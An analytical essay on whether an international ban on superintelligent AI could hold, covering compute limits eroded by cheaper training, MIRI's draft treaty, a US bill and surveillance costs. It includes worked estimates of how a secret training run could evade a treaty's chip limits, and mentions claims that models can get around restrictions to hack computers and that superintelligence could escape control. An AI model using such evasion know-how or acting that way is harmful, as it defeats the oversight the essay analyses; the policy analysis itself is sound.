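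Sotala and Yampolskiy reviewed the existing proposals for relinquishing AGI and rejected all of them. Some writers wanted to outlaw AGI, either permanently or until people found a way to manage its effects on human values. James Hughes objected that research would move to other countries, and that no clear line divides safe AI research from dangerous research. Ray Kurzweil also opposed broad relinquishment, but accepted a "fine-grained" kind that bans particular dangerous parts of a technology and lets general work continue. Other proposals dealt with hardware. Anthony Berglas wanted governments to limit the power of new processors and destroy existing ones, but later told Sotala and Yampolskiy that he no longer believed this could work. Gwern Branwen was more hopeful about controlling chip factories, because they are few and expensive and nobody can build one in secret.

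Sotala and Yampolskiy concluded in their survey that relinquishment has many of the same problems as regulation, "but to a greater extent." They knew of no case in which people had permanently given up a general, multi-use technology like AGI, saw no theoretical reason to expect it in the future, and did not consider such proposals viable.

Their verdict counts strongly against a permanent ban but much less against a long one. They were judging whether people could give up AGI "for good", so a ban that lasted forty years and then ended safely would not contradict them. They also thought AGI would need much less infrastructure than nuclear weapons and be much harder to detect. That was a reasonable guess in 2015, but frontier training has since become a large industrial undertaking. They did not rebut Branwen's point about chip factories. They supported regulation despite its difficulties,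 partly because they considered an arms race one of the worst possible outcomes, even though they thought one uncooperative nation might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

### How Yudkowsky's position changed

In 2001 Yudkowsky called relinquishment "implausible to the point of impossibility." He now campaigns for a global ban, but he still doesn't believe one could last forever. On the website for their 2025 book, he and Nate Soares answer the question *Can a monitoring regime last forever?* with "No. Some other off-ramp will be needed." They expect that researchers would eventually find much more efficient ways to build AI, or that a rogue actor would get around the ban. Even peaceful research on existing models could weaken it, because researchers might learn how to build much more efficient models long before they learned how to give AI the right aims. They write that holding AI back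 forever may be possible in theory, but they guess that it would take "draconian control of people's thoughts and activities."

So Yudkowsky still believes that people can build the technology, that somebody will do so given enough time, and that one success is enough. The title of the book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states the last belief in its strongest form. He also still believes that the means to build it spread, but he now thinks a ban could hold them back for longer. In 2001 he wrote as if relinquishment could postpone a technology by only "a few years", after which a noncompliant state or faction would have it first. The website discusses holding off superintelligence for several decades. The change makes sense if training needs large data centers, because governments that control the chips do not need the consent of every hacker. The missing "we" is then much smaller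 than humanity, perhaps a few dozen governments, although getting even those to agree would be hard.

He also changed his mind about how likely a careful project is to succeed, which is not one of the argument's premises. In 2001 he expected that making an AI friendly would take at most a tenth as many hours of programming as the rest of the work. Care would then slow a project only slightly, and the main drawback of a ban was that it gave the lead to people who cared less about safety. (He also thought that merely calling for relinquishment did harm.) He now believes that any project using current methods would kill everyone, even a careful one. If so, it matters much less who is ahead, and his old objection to a ban is much weaker.

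His plan for the time gained has changed as well. In 2008 he considered waiting for biotechnology to produce smarter researchers who could solve the problem, but he refused to rely on this because it would fail catastrophically if AI came first. He also feared that biology would take too long and that regulators would forbid the experiments. He and Soares now call making people more intelligent the best plan they can think of. They think today's scientists depend too much on trial and error for a problem that people have to solve on the first attempt, and that much smarter researchers might manage it. The ban is meant to remove his earlier objection by keeping AI from coming first.

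His position is consistent, but it works only if smarter researchers are ready before someone breaches the ban, and nobody can predict when either will happen. If biologists need 15 years to learn how to raise human intelligence greatly, and the first people born with the change need another 25 to grow up and learn the field, the ban has to hold for 40 years. If the chance of a breach is 1% a year, the ban has a 67% chance of lasting that long. At 3% a year, it has a 30% chance. Neither figure includes the risk that the smarter researchers fail.

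## Why a ban gets harder to enforce as training gets cheaper

A 40-year ban also has to work against training methods invented after it begins. Plans for a ban usually limit compute, which inspectors can count, because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. A fixed limit becomes less effective whenever researchers find a way to reach the same ability with less compute, as they have been doing since at least 2012.

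MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), sets low limits partly because training is getting cheaper. It would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for runs above 10^22. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in August 2025, had taken about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the limit was already below the state of the art. Governments would also monitor every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, Nvidia AI chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

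Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. On that estimate, a cluster one third the size can do the same job a year later, so inspectors have to find and watch clusters that small to keep the same control. If this went on long enough, ordinary consumer computers would become dangerous. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether governments could monitor those computers, and think it would be wrong even if they could.

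### A forbidden run on 16 chips

Suppose somebody wants to do a training run of 10^24 FLOP in secret on 16 H100s, the most that the treaty leaves unmonitored. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second with 16-bit numbers, and about twice as many with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise. No real training run keeps its chips busy all the time, but an H100 using 8-bit numbers still does about 10^15 operations a second if it is busy half the time. Scher and colleagues call these conditions "realistic but optimistic". With 16-bit numbers and the same idle time, the run would take twice as long.

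Sixteen chips do 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so 10^24 operations take them 6.25 × 10^7 seconds, or 723 days. Few violators would wait two years for one model, so the limit on unmonitored clusters helps enforce the limit on training. But if training efficiency triples every year, after three years the same ability needs a twenty-seventh of the compute, and the run takes 27 days. If efficiency grows sixfold every year, the compute falls by a factor of 36 in two years, and the run takes 20 days.

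This assumes that the new methods work as well in small runs as in large ones, that the cheat knows about them and has enough data, that 16 chips have enough memory, and that the first attempt succeeds. Newer chips make no difference, because the treaty measures computing power in H100 equivalents, so eight chips twice as fast as an H100 use up the same allowance as 16 H100s. The example also covers only the level of ability that 10^24 FLOP of training could produce in 2025, which Scher and colleagues did not expect to be dangerous.

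For a dangerous AI, let *C* be the FLOP needed to train it with today's methods, and let that number fall by a factor *g* each year. If each chip does *s* useful operations a second and the run has to finish in *T* seconds, the number of chips needed *t* years from now is

*N* = *C* / (*g*^*t* × *s* × *T*).

Nobody knows *C*, but if it is 10^27 FLOP and the run has to finish in 100 days, a project today needs about 116,000 chips. The table shows how this number falls.

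| Yearly fall in compute needed | Chips after 2 years | After 4 years | After 6 years | After 8 years | Fewer than 100 chips after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 51,000 | 23,000 | 10,000 | 4,500 | 17 years |
| Threefold | 13,000 | 1,400 | 160 | 18 | 6.4 years |
| Sixfold | 3,200 | 89 | 3 | 1 | 3.9 years |

Scher and colleagues think a cluster of 100,000 chips is easy to find and one of 10,000 probably is too. They are unsure about 1,000, and think clusters of fewer than 100 may become quite difficult to find. If the number of chips needed falls threefold each year, the project in the table goes from easy to find to hard to find in about six years.

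Lowering the limits would gain governments little time. Cutting a limit to a tenth gains 2.1 years if training requirements fall threefold a year, and 1.3 years if they fall sixfold. Halving the largest cluster allowed without monitoring to eight H100s, which Scher and colleagues think may become necessary, gains less than eight months. Slowing the fall would gain much more time. Going from threefold to 1.5-fold a year extends the time in the last column from 6.4 years to 17.

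### Sudden jumps and other kinds of AI

Governments can at least see a steady fall in training compute coming. Scher and colleagues also worry about single discoveries that bring years of savings at once. They estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, which is nearly two years of progress at the threefold rate. In the example with 16 chips, a discovery of that size would shorten the two-year run to about 100 days as soon as the cheat learned of it.

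The transformer may have saved more compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers and small LSTMs, an older design, and compared the compute each needed to predict text equally well. The LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much to reach a fairly low level of accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extending the trend to the amounts of compute used in 2017, the researchers estimated a gap of about 77 times. A discovery's benefit can therefore be modest in a small experiment and much larger in a big run.

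A more recent jump came in late 2024 with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that AI progress sped up around that time on all but one of its metrics. Developers had changed several things at once, including using more reinforcement learning and letting models use more compute while answering. A limit on training covers the reinforcement learning but not the compute used to answer, so a method that gained most of its ability from that compute could get around the limit.

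The third threat in the draft treaty is that a method other than deep learning, the training of large neural networks, could succeed with far less compute. Candidates include AI modeled closely on the brain, fast genetic algorithms and the hand-written rules of older AI. Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty in its present form would not survive if such a method succeeded. Their one good argument that there are methods that need much less compute is that people learn from far less data than today's models do. But the leading models of 2026 are all still neural networks, so this threat is more speculative than the other two.

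### How fast training was getting cheaper by late 2026

The threefold estimate came from a 2024 study led by Anson Ho. A later study produced a higher one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of ability. They then had to separate the effect of better algorithms from the effect of more compute, which is difficult because the two have grown together. They did it by comparing models of different sizes that one developer, Meta, had trained in the same way. Their formula is

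ability = *k* × log(training FLOP) + *b*,

where *k* measures how much ability extra compute buys and *b* measures the quality of the algorithms. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of *e*^(Δ*b*/*k*). Their values of 0.297 for Δ*b* and 0.168 for *k* give a factor of about six.

This estimate is very uncertain because *k* is. Three generations of Meta's models gave yearly factors of 5, 4 and 20, and the full range is 1 to 50, where 1 would mean that a ban doesn't erode. When Ho and colleagues looked only at the models with the best algorithms at each date, the central estimate rose to 9. They also estimated that ability would still have risen by about 0.3 units a year with training compute held fixed, compared with 0.55 for the actual frontier. By those estimates, capping compute but not research would have removed less than half of recent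 progress.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released figures for pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text it has not seen. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives the loss as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and 0.91 for GPT-4. Two years after GPT-4, OpenAI's o3 was still at 0.902. By 2026, a model at about 0.76 was producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. METR calculated from these data, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

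That does not mean the compute needed for a given ability was falling seven times faster. Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation, so some of it comes from spending more. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is a measurement artifact. The commentator Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that OpenAI tested on a small amount of text. The figures are good evidence that progress sped up in 2026, but they don't give a new value for *g*.

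Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 FLOP, and many with far less, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家. The treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP is at most a hundred times lower than what those models used. If the compute needed to match a given model falls threefold a year, a run within that limit could match a Claude model trained with 10^26 FLOP after 4.2 years, or after 2.6 years if it falls sixfold a year.

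Kaplan's post, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, also attributes most of the growth in ability in recent years to algorithmic progress. He made the point while rejecting a proposal by Pachocki, who wanted developers to agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss. Unlike a FLOP limit, a limit on loss does not weaken as training gets cheaper, because it applies to the result of training. But it misses improvements made after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, but they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's index of ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than any of them and scores only 137, so a limit on loss would have stopped it before the more capable o3. Enforcing the limit also requires measuring the model, which inspectors can't do if they haven't found the training run.

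These measurements don't settle the rate, but they make threefold a year look like a cautious assumption if research continues freely.

### The case for restricting research

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. A cap on training compute would stop that growth, but algorithms have been improving at a similar pace, so models trained within the cap would keep getting more capable. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research as well. They call this "normally a bad idea" but see no other way to stop people from reaching superintelligence through better algorithms alone.

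Their restrictions cover four kinds of work:

- methods that would make general AI significantly more capable or dramatically cheaper to train;
- methods for training across many scattered clusters, or for getting around the limits on FLOP;
- advances in manufacturing chips for AI;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

A technical body would sort this work into research that governments monitor and research they forbid, and nobody could fund, teach or publish the forbidden kind. People could still develop AI for particular uses such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery or self-driving cars. The boundary would be hard to draw, an objection James Hughes raised to earlier proposals, because a better way to train a model for drug discovery may also be a better way to train a general one. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that safety research on existing models has the same problem.

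### Whether a ban would slow algorithmic progress

All the rates above come from years when companies were spending more and more on AI. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that AI companies have almost doubled their staff each year. A treaty that closed down their research would presumably slow the discoveries, so we shouldn't assume the old rates would hold under a ban. How much it would slow them depends partly on how much new methods rely on large amounts of compute.

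Gundlach and colleagues have the best evidence that algorithmic progress depends heavily on growth in compute. Earlier work had estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team removed or replaced well-known improvements one at a time in small models and could explain less than a tenfold gain at that scale. Adding improvements from other studies still left the total below a hundredfold. Most of the remaining gain came from two changes that help more as training runs get bigger: the move from the LSTM to the transformer, and a better rule for dividing extra compute between a larger model and more training text. The team concludes that growth in compute, rather than a steady stream of new ideas, may explain most of what people have measured as algorithmic progress.

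If they are right, a cap on compute would also limit much of this progress. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, the gains in their account that do not depend on scale total only about 2.6-fold over those eleven years, or 9% a year. At that rate, the 10^27 FLOP project would take nearly 80 years to shrink below 100 chips, rather than 6.4. Researchers who could not do large runs would also struggle to learn which ideas work at scale. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

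There are two reasons not to rely on the lower figure. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated a long way from models of at most 29 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than frontier models. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would also allow runs far larger than their experiments, so someone evading the ban would still get much of the large-scale benefit of methods that are already public.

Small experiments can also produce real gains. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, volunteers try to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. Between May 2024 and the summer of 2026, they cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. That is a 33-fold gain in 82 steps, or between five- and sixfold a year. METR estimated that each 1% gain took about 16 hours of work, worth about $2,500. A 33-fold gain equals roughly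 350 gains of 1%, so the labor would cost less than a million dollars, though METR stressed that its estimate was very uncertain.

The contest uses eight H100s, half the number the treaty would let anyone keep unmonitored. 4o4-ai's *Evidence on AI R&D Progress from NanoGPT* notes that its lessons may not carry over to large models, because the contest's model has only 124 million adjustable weights and frontier training may work quite differently. But some lessons do carry over. One early record introduced Muon, a better way of adjusting a network's weights, which developers have since used to train far larger models.

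A research ban would therefore probably keep the yearly fall well below threefold, but not as low as 9%. If the fall were 1.5-fold a year, the project in the table would still need more than 100 chips for 17 years. That delay would be very valuable, but it is less than half of the 40 years that raising a generation of smarter researchers might take. To last longer, a ban would have to catch small groups that need only a few chips. Otherwise, governments would have to end the ban safely before those groups succeeded.

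### Whether existing models already undermine a ban

This assumes that people do the research. Scher and colleagues want the halt to come before AI can automate a substantial part of it. Once it can, someone could run an existing model on permitted chips to find more efficient algorithms, which would make up for the limits on hardware without any forbidden training. Governments would then have to control how people run models as well as how they train them.

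Stopping people from using finished models to develop better algorithms would be much harder than stopping training. With the methods of 2025, training needs far faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so inspectors could block training but still let finished models run by limiting those connections. But a data center answering customers' questions uses its chips in much the same way as one working on better algorithms. To tell them apart, inspectors would have to look at what the model was doing, which could expose users' private data and trade secrets. Running a model of a given ability also gets cheaper. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that, after allowing for better hardware, the cost falls about 3.2-fold a year for models that can answer a set of hard science questions equally well.

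In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models did not obviously seem capable of substantially advancing superintelligence in this way. By autumn 2026, that judgment looked out of date for the best models inside the leading companies. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, which is the effect the treaty's drafters wanted to avoid. If AI also doubled the pace of algorithmic discoveries, the compute needed would fall ninefold each year instead of threefold, and the 10^27 FLOP project would need fewer than 100 chips after 3.2 years.

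Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR, after reading the study, thought Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. OpenAI says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. Pachocki thinks an avalanche of discoveries in pretraining, like the one OpenAI had seen in mathematics, is conceivable as soon as 2027.

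Other evidence suggests that the models were still helpers. Anthropic's staff told METR that research advanced mainly with AI assistance, not through fully autonomous work, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Some employees guessed that the latest model made them up to 12 times faster, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. METR let six models work on the NanoGPT speedrun, with up to $10,000 for each run. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, sped up the training by about 1% and 1.5%, while GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress. Once spending passed about $3,300, a person was better value than any of the models. These results were published in July, and stronger models have come out since.

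The two sets of findings are consistent because an assistant can double a large, well-equipped research team's output without being able to replace the team. A ban would break up such teams, and a small secret group would still get some benefit from the same assistant, but less. The gap between assisting a team and replacing one may also close soon. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR saw signs that autonomous contributions would play a larger role. It also saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress over the next year, though it had little confidence in this second point.

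By late 2026, existing models could probably already undermine a ban inside at least one company, but they had not reached the point where anyone with a small cluster could use them to do the research alone. Governments that signed a treaty in December 2026 would need to control the use of the strongest models from the first day. That would be easiest for the unreleased models that drove the speed-up at Anthropic, because only the company held them. Governments may also learn late that a model has become dangerous to leave running. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR compared Anthropic's public August risk report with nonpublic data and found that the public version understated the acceleration.

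A ban is harder to enforce on models whose weights are already public. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and released the weights of many of them. The draft treaty would forbid anyone to retrain these with more than 10^23 FLOP, but Scher and colleagues see no feasible way to stop people from running them. If a developer releases the weights of a model that can do AI research on its own, a later treaty could not recall them.

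## What a lasting ban would require, and its cost in liberty

If governments agreed to a halt before anyone released such a model, they could enforce it mostly by controlling chips. Even in this easiest case, they would need an elaborate international system. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI describes one in enough detail to show who would have to give up what.

### Inside MIRI's draft treaty

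The United States and China would lead a coalition of states. At first they would be the only members of its Executive Council, which would act by consensus, so either could block any decision. A technical body under a director-general would do the daily work. In an emergency the director-general could change the FLOP limits or the research rules at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

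The two countries would then have to bring in everyone else. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. These estimates cover only the time needed to reach the 2025 frontier, and nobody knows how much longer it would take to reach superintelligence. The drafters want a global halt because other developers could catch up. Countries that joined could own AI chips and chip factories under supervision, while the rest could buy neither from members and might face sanctions.

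Anyone could train a model with less than 10^22 FLOP, which takes 16 H100s about a week. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to show the technical body the training code and data, and could use only methods on an approved list. An American and a Chinese inspector at the site would both have to agree before the run began. The technical body could ask for copies of the half-trained model and stop the run if its abilities looked worrying. The ban on runs above 10^24 FLOP would have exceptions for work such as medical technology or self-driving cars.

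These rules work only if inspectors know where the chips are. Within 120 days, each country would have to find every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, move it into a declared site, and register the type, number and location of its chips. It would update the register every 90 days and announce any transfer 14 days ahead. Large data centers could stay where they are and keep their owners. Smaller clusters might have to move into a larger building, and their owners would use them remotely. Intelligence agencies probably know about the biggest sites already, and police would look for smaller ones through sales records and interviews with the technicians who build data centers.

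At the declared sites, inspectors would check what the chips are doing, using cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and reruns of declared work. If they could not tell, the owner would have to switch the chips off. Monitors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data center. This would be easier because one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and another, ASML, makes all the machines that print their finest patterns. The council could also cap yearly production to prevent an *overhang*, a stock of unused chips that would allow a sudden jump in AI ability if a country left the treaty.

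Limits on research are harder to check because satellites cannot detect a new algorithm. The drafters therefore propose monitoring the people who could invent one. They think only thousands or tens of thousands have the necessary skills. The leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers who had worked on forbidden topics, track where they worked, and place auditors in organizations whose work was close to forbidden research. Whistleblowers and their families could get asylum, and employers could not enforce secrecy agreements that covered violations.

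A member could also ask for a *challenge inspection* of a suspicious site. If the Executive Council agreed by consensus, the host country would have to open the site within 24 hours. As long as the council consists of the United States and China, each could veto an inspection on its own soil. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for the draft, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of its council vote against it. The draft is therefore much better at policing small countries than the two most likely to build the banned AI. To make up for this, the United States and China would spy on each other, as they already do.

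According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, states could first respond to violations with trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If nothing else worked, they could carry out targeted cyber or military attacks on the facilities, including those of countries that had never signed. An attacker would have to explain itself publicly, limit harm to bystanders and stop once the forbidden work had stopped, and the Executive Council would review the attack. Such action would be easier to justify because, under one clause, anyone who develops AI beyond the limits without permission is assumed to be trying to build superintelligence, so a prosecutor or a general would not have to prove intent.

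Most people would notice little of this. They could keep using existing chatbots, and very few individuals own half a million dollars' worth of AI chips. AI companies, chip makers and researchers would bear most of the burden, and the researchers would lose the most personal freedom. They could not publish or teach some of what they know, and officials would track their careers. Scher and colleagues cite the American "born secret" doctrine, under which information about nuclear weapons is classified from the moment anyone thinks of it, even a private citizen. Whether the First Amendment allows this is unsettled, because the government dropped the 1979 case that might have decided it. Scher and colleagues also suggest countries might explore treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

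The drafters do not intend the ban to be permanent. They suggest lifting it once alignment researchers have a years-long record of solving the problems they set out to solve, experts agree that their methods would work on a superintelligence, strong controls on misuse are in place, and there is a cautious, globally monitored project to build the technology. Members would review the treaty every three years and could leave on 12 months' notice. During that time, the other members could make sure that the departing state kept no means of building superintelligence, which would be practical with a small country but hardly with the United States or China.

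The draft admits that the treaty may not last as long as it needs to. World leaders might one day have to choose between the risk that a secret project succeeds despite the treaty and the risk of cancelling the treaty and building superintelligence themselves.

### The American bill

A treaty of this kind would need national laws behind it. The most far-reaching proposal in the United States is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Casar introduced on 23 September. Their definition of superintelligence at first included AI that only matches people, but they had narrowed it by then. According to their press release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the narrower definition covers AI that exceeds people "across most domains" or could destroy or disempower humanity.

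The bill would permanently ban such systems and pause other advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set safety rules. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026) adds that developers of qualifying models would need federal authorization, and that the department could order a dangerous system disconnected from the internet or made inoperative. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years. Under what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", a company could forfeit assets and lose its authorization to operate.

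The libertarian magazine Reason objects in *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) that the bill would reach much further than superintelligence. The bill lists six "precursor" characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence, and would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of them. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. The sponsors' own press release had warned that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers, which is another trait on the list. Reason concludes that, by the sponsors' own account, the bill would outlaw the AI that leading laboratories are building now. It also objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

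Tom's Guide is less alarmed and expects that the bill would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. Which models it would cover depends on how a court would read "automate". If doing some research tasks without help is enough, the strongest models of 2026 qualify. If a model has to run the whole process of AI research, probably no public model does. The alternative test, "greatly accelerate", is no easier to apply, because lawyers could argue for years about whether the speed-up that METR found at Anthropic was great enough. Reason is right that the wording could cover current frontier models, but a press release does not settle whether it does.

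The sponsors have a reason to write the ban broadly, since a law against finished superintelligence would apply only once somebody had built one, which may be too late. MIRI's draft also sets its limits well short of the danger, but it limits FLOP, which a developer can count before starting. The bill limits traits, which a developer may discover only after training, when it already possesses the forbidden system. Because recklessness is enough for a conviction, cautious companies would stay far from the line, which may be what the sponsors want. The ban on possession is harder to defend. If a model with published weights turned out to have a listed trait, a student who had downloaded it could be breaking the law, whereas MIRI's draft would let the student keep running it.

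In November, Casar told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement would be a priority in the next Congress and might attract Republicans. When the interviewer asked how such a ban would work, he referred to the larger bill. According to Reason, that bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it. A narrow law would need the definition even more, because companies use the term loosely.

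An American law alone would gain little time if the six-month estimate is about right. The sponsors know this, and their bill would commit the United States to seeking international agreements and using export controls. The controls could slow rivals somewhat because Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the world's AI chips.

### What a ban without end would add

All these measures rely on training being too big to hide. The hypothetical project described earlier needs 10^27 FLOP in 100 days. MIRI puts one H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, a single home computer could do the job after 12 or 13 years. If a research ban slows the fall to 1.5-fold a year, it would take 31 to 34 years. Even the slower rate would bring training into people's homes within the 40 years that Yudkowsky and Soares might need for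 their smarter researchers. The real times might be longer, since a home computer has little memory and methods may stop improving before they get that far.

Once everyone owns enough hardware to build such an AI, counting chips in data centers achieves nothing. The draft treaty has no stage for this situation because its drafters reject monitoring home computers. Yudkowsky and Soares do describe such a stage, guessing that holding AI back forever would take "draconian control" of what people think and do. The control would extend to thought because a would-be builder would lack only knowledge of the method.

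Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* sets out the general problem and is the source of the urn metaphor that Ladish borrowed. His example of a black ball, an invention that destroys the civilization that makes it, was a nuclear weapon that anyone could build at home from glass, metal and a battery. Physicists in the 1930s did not know that bombs would need rare materials and large factories. If bombs had been that easy to make, he argued, civilization could hardly have survived in its present form, because among billions of people a few will always want to cause as much destruction as they can.

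Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states have limited means of preventing crimes, there is no reliable way to make states cooperate on global problems, and people have very diverse motives. Bostrom defined devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of global output for over a decade. He did not claim to have proved the hypothesis, only that nobody has good grounds for being confident that it is false.

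A dangerous AI that anyone could train at home would be a black ball of the same kind as the homemade bomb. Bostrom considered four responses: restricting technology, changing people's motives, policing that stops nearly every attempt in advance, and effective global governance. He expected the first two to help only in limited ways. He illustrated the third with a "high-tech panopticon", in which everyone would wear a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag would continuously upload encrypted video and sound for AI to interpret in real time. If the AI flagged something suspicious, an officer at a monitoring station would look at the feed, and could speak to the wearer or send a drone or the police. People could take the tag off only in places with enough other sensors. Software would blur intimate body parts, and the officers would also be monitored.

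Bostrom estimated that if the system cost about $140 per person per year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1% of global output. For the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, that comes to about $1.1 trillion a year. He thought the system might even pay for itself by preventing ordinary crime, so money would probably not be the obstacle.

Accuracy would be a bigger one. The table shows how many attempts the authorities must stop to keep the yearly chance of a breach at 1%, assuming that one in a million of the people able to build the technology tries to do so each year and that every missed attempt succeeds. The group sizes, except in the last row, are rough figures from Scher and colleagues.

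| People able to build it | Attempts a year | Share the authorities must stop |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (technical staff at leading AI companies) | 0.005 | None |
| 70,000 (people who attend top AI conferences) | 0.07 | 86% |
| 10 million (people with basic technical knowledge of AI) | 10 | 99.9% |
| 8 billion (everyone) | 8,000 | 99.9999% |

The rate of one in a million is invented, but the pattern holds for any rate. While only a few thousand people could do it, interviews and whistleblowers might be enough. Once ten million could, the authorities would have to stop nearly every attempt. A monitoring system that wrongly flagged each person only once in a thousand years, on average, would still produce about 22,000 false alarms a day worldwide. There would be 22 real attempts a day in the last row of the table, and one every five weeks in the row above.

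Bostrom's neck tag would also work better against homemade bombs than homemade AI. A camera can recognize somebody assembling a device, but a person training a forbidden model looks like anyone else at a keyboard, so the authorities would have to monitor the computer itself. Governments might therefore do better to control computers than people, by allowing only machines that run approved software and report their activity. People would not have to wear the tag, but the authorities could see almost everything anyone writes, reads or says through a computer. People could also no longer write a program and run it without permission. Older, unlocked machines would remain in use for years, and the police would have to collect them.

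### Whether the apparatus could become a tyranny

A government can use any of these powers for other ends. A list of researchers and their employers, built to enforce the ban, also helps a government find critics. Officials who can switch off chips remotely can switch off the data center of a newspaper or a rival party. Scher and colleagues accept that authoritarians could abuse centralized AI infrastructure, monitored training and the tracking of researchers. The danger is far greater with surveillance on the scale Bostrom describes, because a government that can watch everyone can find its opponents before they organize. Tyrannies have often ended through revolt, defeat in war or pressure from freer neighbors. A worldwide system would have no neighbors to defeat or pressure it, and its surveillance would make revolt almost impossible to plan.

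A milder form of the worry already applies to the American bill. *Bern notice*, an opinion column in the conservative outlet Blaze Media, warns that a cabinet-level department deciding which AI systems may proceed would become politicized. A president who favors superintelligence, as Trump does, could appoint a secretary who approves the systems the bill's sponsors wanted to prevent, or who refuses permission to companies out of favor.

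Scher and colleagues reply that the present path is worse, because a private company will probably build superintelligence with little public oversight. If it obeyed its makers, they think, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in existence and could make their rule permanent. They argue that a ban gives governments time to build institutions that could prevent this. They add that governments already inspect nuclear sites, control exports and conduct extensive surveillance. Shared international control, narrow legal powers and openness, they say, would reduce the danger of abuse.

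Much of this reply holds for a ban lasting a few decades. The powers in the draft cover large clusters of chips and a fairly small profession, and would not apply to most people. But the reply compares the ban only with an unregulated race, and ignores options such as licensing and strict public oversight of the leading companies. It also fits poorly with the drafters' main argument, which is that superintelligence built with current methods would most likely escape everyone's control. In that case no small group would end up ruling the world, and the reason to risk authoritarian government would be to avoid extinction. That is a weightier reason, but only people who share the drafters' estimate of the danger will accept it.

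The draft would also distribute power unevenly. Two governments would hold vetoes over the treaty, and sensitive sites, such as those of armies and intelligence agencies, could receive lighter inspection than other data centers. The drafters allow this because states would otherwise refuse to sign. The institutions with the most power to abuse AI could therefore face less scrutiny than a company training a medical model.

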